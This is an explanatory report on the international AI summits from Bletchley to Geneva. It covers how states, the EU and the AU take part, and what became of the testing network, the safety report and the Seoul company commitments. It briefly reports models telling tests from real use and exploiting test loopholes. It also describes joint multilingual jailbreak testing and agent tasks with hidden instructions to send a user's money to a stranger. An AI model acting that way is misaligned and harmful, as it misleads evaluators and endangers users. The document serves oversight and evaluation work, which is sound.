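# International AI summits from Bletchley to Geneva: how the European Union, the African Union and national governments take part, and what became of their declarations

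## What the AI summits are and who takes part

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments discuss artificial intelligence (AI). Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park, north of London, in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) will host the one after that in 2028. Presidents, prime ministers and other ministers attend, along with AI companies, researchers and campaign groups. All four summits so far have ended with a declaration endorsed by governments, and none of the declarations is legally binding.

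### Why governments met in 2023

Governments had written principles for AI before the summits began. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, agreed a set in 2019, and the G20 group of large economies adopted similar ones the same year. The Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA traces this history in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* and finds much the same weakness throughout: nobody could enforce the principles or hold anyone to account for them. Membership also had gaps, as the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that the G7 launched, left out China.

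OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2023 several companies were building general-purpose models whose abilities they could not reliably predict. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines the term as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It also includes some specialised systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The definition sets no fixed threshold, so a model that qualified as frontier AI in 2023 may no longer qualify three years later.

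The governments had two main worries about such models. Somebody might misuse one, for instance to attack computer networks or help make a biological weapon, or a model might act in ways its developers had not intended and could not control. Either problem would cross borders, since a model trained in one country can have users in most others within days. The G7, the G20 and the United Nations already discussed AI, but *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a memo first issued in January 2025, points out that none of them concentrated on the most capable systems. Britain announced in June 2023 that it would host a summit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the purpose was to find the next steps for developing frontier AI safely.

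### How a summit works

The AI summits have no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. They also have no agreed procedure for choosing a host, so countries volunteer. The Swiss government declared its interest and settled the financing before President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

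The host has a great deal of power because it decides whom to invite and what the meeting is about, and prepares the text that the others will be asked to endorse. Britain kept the first summit small and called it the AI Safety Summit. France called its own the AI Action Summit, drew participants from more than 100 countries and added subjects such as the future of work. India called its summit the AI Impact Summit and arranged the programme around seven "chakras", or pillars. Switzerland has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for Geneva, according to the Federal Office of Communications in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

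*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the summits as a "hook" for governments' national announcements and gives as an example the American executive order on AI, which came out just before Bletchley.

Officials negotiate most of the wording before delegates travel. Officials from the EU's member states discussed drafts of the Paris text on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and had the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The same officials received a revised New Delhi draft on 10 February 2026, nine days before leaders met (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026).

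According to the January 2025 memo, this loose structure attracted heads of government because each host could build the event around its own priorities. It also made the summits inconsistent from one to the next, but on balance, in the memo's assessment, the flexible model had worked well so far. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), however, found the same informal structures still in place in July 2026, concluded that they limit the series' long-term effect on policy, and called for a more durable secretariat.

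| Date | Host | Name | Main text | Number endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea (Seoul), with the UK as co-chair | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU |
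| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris), with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Paris Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 57 countries and 15 organisations |
| 19 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit | None yet | – |
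| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | – | None yet | – |

A country or organisation endorses a summit text by letting the host print its name under it. The Seoul figures come from Australia's Department of Industry, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Published counts differ for Paris and New Delhi. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives more than 60 countries for Paris. The French president's office issued its own list on the summit's last day, in the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice. For New Delhi, Fortune reported 88 countries and organisations in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), when the text came out late on the Saturday. The list from India's Ministry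 of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names, so a few probably joined afterwards.

The Paris list is also unusual because the 15 organisations on it include the AI company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and a European consumer group. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that only government representatives subscribed to the summit declarations, but this is not true of the Paris declaration.

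The summits have no formal membership, so governments can take part in some and not others. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, recounts that China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul texts, though it did not rule out a return. It returned for Paris and New Delhi. A comparison of the published lists shows that only 18 countries and the EU endorsed a text during all four summits. New Zealand is a nineteenth country if its late endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration counts. Britain, which started the series, is not among them, and neither are the United States and China.

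### Declarations, commitments and treaties

A declaration is a political text in which governments publicly state what they believe or intend. A government that later acts differently may be embarrassed, but it will not be taken to court. At Bletchley, governments resolved "to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", but set no date, budget or minimum size for the network, so even a very small effort could count as support.

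A commitment is a promise specific enough for an outsider to check whether it was kept. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Samsung, promised to publish their frameworks for dealing with severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Anyone could then check a company's website to see whether it had done so. The promise was voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline broke no law.

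A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that consent to it. States usually consent by ratifying the treaty at home. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, countries took on a legal duty to phase out substances that damage the ozone layer.

How precise a promise is and whether it is legally binding are separate questions. The companies at Seoul made a fairly exact promise that is not legally binding, while treaties can contain binding clauses so general that governments argue for decades about what they require. Most of the wording in the summit declarations is neither exact nor binding. Occasionally, though, a government or company has promised something definite, and in those cases it is possible to check what it later did.

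### States, the European Union and the African Union

Most of the names on every list are states. A state's parliament can turn a promise into law, and its finance ministry can fund a laboratory to test models. China, for instance, issued rules on generative AI services in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit. A state can also reverse its policy. MP-IDSA notes that President Trump rescinded the American executive order on AI in January 2025, about fifteen months after its launch. The United States' endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration did not legally prevent him from doing so.

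States also have limited reach, because few have a frontier AI company on their territory. Kenya, for example, can set conditions for using a model in Kenya, but it has little say over how a company in California trains it.

The European Union's 27 member countries have given it the power to legislate in certain fields. EU regulations apply in all 27 without each national parliament having to pass them. The AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose, is one such regulation. The EU therefore appears beside states in summit texts. The Bletchley Declaration lists it alphabetically among the countries, between China and France, and a note at the end explains that "countries" includes international organisations acting within their "legislative or executive competences". The member states can also endorse separately, and all 27 did so in Paris. The European Commission,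 the EU's executive arm, endorses on behalf of the Union once the member governments agree. Its endorsement does not create new EU law, but the EU can legislate afterwards.

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, works quite differently from the European Union, though the two look similar on a list of endorsers. Its permanent administration, the AU Commission in Addis Ababa, acts for the Union between meetings, but decisions still rest largely with an Assembly of heads of state that typically meets once a year, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies in *Overcoming Challenges to Implement the African Union's Reforms*. The Assembly and the AU's other bodies can adopt policies, such as the Continental AI Strategy of 2024, which the member states are supposed to carry out.

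The AU can also draft treaties, but each member state decides whether to ratify them. In most cases, a treaty takes effect only after at least 15 states, or half the membership, have ratified it, according to *Non-ratification of AU treaties slows down Africa flagship projects' implementation*, a sponsored article in The EastAfrican. It then binds only the states that have ratified it.

The AU's members have mostly wanted it this way. They have routinely blocked attempts to give it real enforcement power, Africanews reported in *African Union holds summit* (2026), and the organisation missed deadlines in 2020 and 2025 to fund itself. *The Imperative to Strengthen Our Union* (2017), which summarises a review of the AU's workings, says that a chronic failure to see decisions through had produced a "crisis of implementation". That review is nearly ten years old, but the 2026 reporting suggests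 that the problem remains.

The endorsers of a summit text can have very different powers to act on it. If a text promised that AI developers would have to test their models before releasing them, a state that endorsed it could pass a law to that effect, if its parliament agreed. The EU could adopt one regulation that bound developers across 27 countries, within the fields where it has power to act. The AU Commission could draft a model law, train officials or bring ministers together, but only its members, up to 55 governments, could impose the testing requirement.

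### Four questions to ask of a promise

Promises from such different bodies are hard to compare by their wording alone. Four questions help, and they apply equally to a government's pledge and a company's:

1. **Who promised?** The answer shows whether the promiser had the power to deliver, or needed somebody else to act.
2. **What exactly, and by when?** A promise to "support" or "strengthen" something with no date attached is one that nobody can clearly break.
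3. **Who checks?** The series has no standing body with that job. After the Seoul deadline passed, a civil society group published its own tracker of what the companies had done.
4. **What has happened since?** The evidence lies mostly outside the summits, in laws, budgets, published safety frameworks and test results.

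## Bletchley 2023: a shared statement of risk, a scientific report and the safety institutes

In the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, 28 countries and the EU named misuse and loss of control as their main concerns about frontier AI models, and added that the models might make disinformation worse. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do. Researchers had given such warnings for years, but it was unusual for both the United States and China to endorse them.

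The governments' agenda was to identify the risks they had in common and build a shared scientific understanding of them, with each country writing its own policies in response. They gave AI developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and monitor dangerous capabilities.

The governments left out nearly everything that would have made the declaration enforceable. It contains no duty to test a model, no level of risk at which a developer has to stop, and no body to check on anyone. It does not mention military uses of AI. In five places, governments are to cooperate or act "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and their approaches may differ with national circumstances. They are also to consider regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate". Such vague wording was probably necessary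 for both the United States and China to agree to the text. The closest it comes to a commitment is the closing line about meeting again in 2024, which the governments did in Seoul.

### Who came from Africa

Three African states (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) endorsed the declaration, but the African Union did not. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of confirmed attendees, includes the European Commission under multilateral organisations, along with the Council of Europe, the United Nations, UNESCO, the OECD, the ITU and the Global Partnership on AI. It does not include the African Union Commission.

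One African Union body, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, was on the list. The organisers oddly put the commission, which monitors the continent's human rights charter, under "Academia and civil society", among universities and campaign groups. Britain did not publish its invitations with the list, so it is unclear whether the AU Commission was invited and declined. The list also does not fully match the declaration's endorsers. Chile endorsed the declaration but is not on the list, and New Zealand, which is listed, endorsed it only in October 2024.

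The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists Rwanda as the only African government at the Seoul summit six months later, and the African Union was again absent. Britain's invitations to Bletchley also affected the scientific report, because its organisers took their advisers from the invited countries.

### The International AI Safety Report

On the summit's second day Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to chair a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) says that Bengio and a group of academics would summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations and publish before the next summit. Britain would provide the secretariat. This plan was far more specific than anything in the declaration because it named a person,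 a product and a deadline, and Britain could do its part without waiting for anyone else.

Bengio's team met the deadline with an interim version in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, according to the UK government. The second edition, by then called the International AI Safety Report, came out in February 2026, two weeks before leaders met in New Delhi.

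Governments take part by nominating advisers to an Expert Advisory Panel. Each of the 30 countries invited to Bletchley may nominate one person, as may the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The African Union has no seat. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a membership list updated in July 2025, shows that governments chose different kinds of advisers. Brazil nominated a computer science professor and Japan the chief technology officer of Sony, while Kenya and Nigeria each nominated someone from their technology ministry. Rwanda nominated Crystal Rugege, who runs a technology policy centre there. The EU's adviser came from the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with general-purpose models. Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone at that point.

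Nominating someone to the panel lets a government see the draft early and comment on it, but not veto it. The panel gives technical feedback, and the writers decide what to include. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A country that backs the Report therefore does not necessarily accept its findings.

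Even so, the United States withdrew from the panel. In July 2025 the membership list still included an American nominee, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The panel for the February 2026 edition has advisers from 29 countries. China kept its adviser but the United States has none, and Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to support the edition.

The content probably suffered little. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Berkeley worked on the second edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it. The loss is more likely to be in the report's reception. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and the government with the most influence over frontier AI companies no longer has an official with that job.

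Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the Report's scope. The first full edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, whereas the second concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) noted. The Report therefore moved back towards the Bletchley agenda while the summits were taking on more topics.

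The report's main theme is an "evidence dilemma", in which models improve faster than evidence about their risks arrives. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. The 2026 edition reports that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so evaluators such as the safety institutes may miss a dangerous capability before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

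It is much harder to find a government that decided something because of the Report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second edition. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued in his that safety in the Global South depends on inclusion and fair access to computing power and data, which was close to his own summit's programme. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that officials updated in June 2026, summarises the findings and names the Australian adviser. In these cases governments publicised the Report more than they used it. The Report is designed to make no recommendations, so governments have nothing specific to adopt or reject. Officials may well have relied on it in private, but outsiders cannot check.

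### From two institutes to a network

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States both announced one at the time of Bletchley, and *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the American think tank CSIS, counts them among the summit's major tangible outcomes. Other governments followed, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 a group of governments issued a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science. Their institutes met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to launch a network.

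The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) announced "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" in its mission statement. The network had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It had the same members in July 2026.

The governments at Bletchley resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" research network. Only nine of the 28 countries that endorsed the declaration belong to the network of safety institutes, along with the EU. China, India, Nigeria and Rwanda are not members, and Kenya is the only African country that is.

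The EU takes part in the network through its AI Office, which has the capacity to run tests. In July 2025 the office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). France is a separate member. The African Union has no comparable office, so Kenya represents only itself and the other 54 member states are unrepresented.

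### What the institutes tested together

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second and presented it in Paris in February 2025, in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but much of the testing happens in English, so the exercise tested whether models still refuse such requests in other languages.

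*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested models in different languages. They took 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Some prompts were harmless, to check whether the models refused too much. The institutes translated all or part of the set into each of nine languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi, Telugu and Mandarin. Singapore then ran the prompts on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language marked it again.

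Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, typically within 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest for intellectual property. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, a model sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. The automatic marker was useful as a first pass but missed subtle cases, so the institutes concluded that people still had to check its results.

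The evidence is limited because each result rests on a single run, most languages had few annotators, and literal translation produced some strange prompts, with English names in the middle of non-English sentences. Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative, and they are best taken as a warning against relying on tests in English.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as reading a file or sending an email. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Singapore led the tests on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led those on cybersecurity. For the fraud and leakage tests, the institutes gave two agents tasks in nine languages, with simulated tools so that a mistake could not hurt anyone.

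Some of the tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others the danger was hidden, such as an instruction in an ordinary file to send the user's money to a stranger, which the agent had to ignore while carrying on with its task. In another group the user had been careless, for instance by asking the agent to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the rest came from existing public test sets.

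Two further models acted as judges this time. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that these judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, so no national institute represented Telugu or Hindi.

Adan and colleagues checked the published records of all three exercises for what each member had done. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises, from marking Kiswahili answers to designing tasks, and its staff are credited as co-authors of both reports. But the records do not show Kenya running a model in any exercise. Others ran its fraud tasks, and the scoring used instruments from elsewhere.

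Canada's position was similar, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. They do show that an institute can contribute a good deal to a joint test without demonstrating that it could repeat the test alone. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

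The joint exercises put little pressure on companies. Their purpose was to improve testing methods, and neither Vij and colleagues nor Seah and colleagues disclosed which model had produced which result, so no developer had to answer for a bad score. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025.

### The network drops "safety" from its name

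In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", as the news service MLex noted in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and stressed public trust, adoption and jobs. Britain became the network's coordinator.

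The work changed less than the name, since measuring what models can do had always been central to it, but the aims became more general. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published after the San Diego meeting, says the members agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures.

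The same post leaves open whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. Governments at Bletchley had wanted tests because they feared particular harms, but two years later their technical staff had not settled whether a test must address a particular harm. There is a reasonable case for leaving this open, since many useful measurements, such as scores on public benchmarks, are not tied to a specific danger.

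The members finished their first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities, keeping records and making results comparable. Guidance on agents is to follow. The guidance is voluntary, but shared methods would make it easier for countries to trust each other's results.

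### What became of the agreement on testing before release

The most concrete idea at Bletchley was that governments should help test new models before their public release. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies discussed it on the second day, and Britain issued the result as a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Neither China nor any African state took part in the discussion.

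In the statement, the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. Governments planned to invest in their own ability to test models and, if they could do so safely, to share results with other countries where a model would be deployed. This is weaker than what people often describe, an agreement by the companies to let governments test their models. No company promised to hand over a model, let alone by a fixed time before release, and the statement did not set out what should happen if a test went badly. The only part close to a deadline applied to Britain's own institute, which was to have its testing process ready for the models due out in 2024.

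Some testing did follow in late 2024, when the British and American institutes examined two models before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The companies submitted both voluntarily.

By the summer of 2026 the American government was putting more pressure on AI companies. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", because officials had asked for time to assess its capabilities, and opened it to the public on 9 July. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities. This is close to the aim of the Bletchley statement, which was for governments to examine powerful models from their own countries before public release.

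The international half of the idea has fared worse. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish the text. Other governments, such as Kenya's or Germany's, cannot tell from the outside what tests an American model had to pass, and it is unclear whether the United States shares the results with anyone.

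Companies have meanwhile made new promises to admit outside evaluators. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that the results are useful. This is a fair concern if models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The Bletchley statement treated access mainly as a matter of cooperation between governments and companies, but an evaluator with full cooperation can still reach the wrong conclusion.

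### Whether technical cooperation lasts longer than political agreement

Technical cooperation may last better than political texts, since scientists and testers have kept meeting while their governments changed course. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future (quoted in Axios, 2025). Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An analysis in Lawfare finds the same shift in the G7, from concern about safety to messages about prosperity. Yet both institutes were still in the network in July 2026, and the Report had reached its second edition.

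Politics still affected the Bletchley initiatives. The United States left the Report's panel and did not take part in the third joint test, and the network dropped the word "safety", which had become awkward in Washington, from its name. Cooperation has also narrowed, as a comparison of the participants in each initiative shows.

| | United States | China | European Union | African states | African Union |
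|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | No |
| Statement on safety testing, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | None | No |
| Report's advisory panel, 2026 edition | No | Yes | Yes | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | No |
| Network of institutes, July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Kenya | No |

The declaration stood out because both the United States and China endorsed it. By 2026, neither of the technical projects that grew out of it included both governments. China advises on the Report, and the United States belongs to the network. Their officials therefore don't work together through either project on the "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" that both countries endorsed in 2023.

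The projects may have survived partly because they require little of governments. A government can nominate an adviser and ignore the Report, or send staff to a joint test without changing any rule at home. Testing unreleased models was more demanding, with commercial secrets and national security at stake, and governments have mostly done it alone or with a close ally.

Both projects also depend heavily on Britain. Staff of its AI Security Institute make up much of the Report's secretariat, alongside Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The institute also coordinates the network. The Report and the network have so far survived a change in US policy. A similar change in British policy would be harder to survive, because both could lose their organisers at once.

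## Seoul 2024: what companies and governments promised about dangerous capabilities

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies promised to publish the limits they would set for their own models. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on proposals for limits that countries could share. Both groups aimed to do this by the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten of the sixteen companies had published a framework by March 2025, but the governments never produced their proposals.

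The leaders' Seoul Declaration added little on dangerous capabilities. According to the text published by Australia's Department of Industry, its endorsers supported the new safety institutes, described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", and merely took note of the companies' promises. The other two documents contain the detail.

### What the companies promised

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. Two were from South Korea (Samsung Electronics and Naver) and two from the UAE (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The others were Cohere from Canada, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China, and Mistral AI from France,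 the only company from the EU. None were from Africa.

Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. British officials last added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to the update history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba never joined.

Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs on what the companies' approach must include. Most of these paragraphs give the companies some discretion.

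| Paragraph | What each company promised | Room left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess the risks of a model before releasing it, and before and during training | Assessment around training only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain them and give examples | Home governments have a say "as appropriate" |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased models from theft | It chooses the measures |
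| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or release the model | It judges the remaining risk itself |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | No minimum amount |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | It decides what is enough |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out paragraphs I to VI | It may hold back dangerous or commercially sensitive details |
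| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its compliance | Only "if at all" |

Paragraphs II and IV matter most. A threshold is the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough that the company must act. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before it can release the model.

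If no safeguard is good enough, paragraph IV commits the company not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all", which was the most ambitious promise made at Seoul. Bengio welcomed it at the time but said governments would obviously have to add regulation.

The companies also kept the right to change their approach as the science developed, but promised to announce any changes publicly and give their reasons. They did not agree on who would check, although they accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

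### Who published a framework

In March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. Ten were from the original sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was still marked as a draft. The other two were Magic and NVIDIA.

Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung were less clear cases. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not published a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

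The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, ran the tracker that graded the companies against the wording of the Commitments. In a press release nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the thresholds vague even at companies that did comparatively well, such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

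The six companies that missed the deadline had still published no framework by December 2025, when METR counted the same twelve frameworks as before. Mistral and Z.ai remained without one in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year. Z.ai's lack of a framework is especially strange because its chief executive, Peng Zhang, has signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

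Mistral may have written a framework that the public cannot see, because it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies give one to the EU's AI Office. It objected to the institute's index on other grounds in a statement to Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026), arguing that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models and build in the safety controls they need. The complaint about the grading is reasonable, but it does not explain why Mistral published no framework, since Meta also released models for anyone to download and did publish one.

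### What the frameworks contain

The most detailed study comes from SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve documents on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company scored 0% on a criterion it had not mentioned and 100% on one it had met to the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

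The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of known methods does not fully explain the low scores.

The results can be compared with METR's count of the frameworks that include thresholds and conditions for stopping, the subjects of paragraphs II and IV. Both predate the changes Anthropic made in 2026.

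| Company | Score (Stelling and colleagues) | Capability thresholds (METR) | Conditions for halting release (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
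| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

Only six of the twelve companies that published had all three elements. Those six also had the highest scores, which is some evidence that the two groups of researchers were picking up the same differences.

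Even the better frameworks are hard to hold a company to. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. It was also often unclear who had the final say on whether to stop.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against an ideal from much older industries, not against the Seoul text, so 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promise. They also assessed only what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety document that its framework had promised. Another reason for caution is that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

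The Future of Life Institute looked more broadly at how companies behave as well as what they write. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. On safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while Mistral failed. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for tough action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The grades are therefore best read as the opinion of informed critics, although anyone can check whether Mistral has published a framework.

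### Fuller frameworks and weaker promises to stop

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safety measures each would require. Anthropic would pause development and release if a model was about to reach the next level before its safety measures were ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

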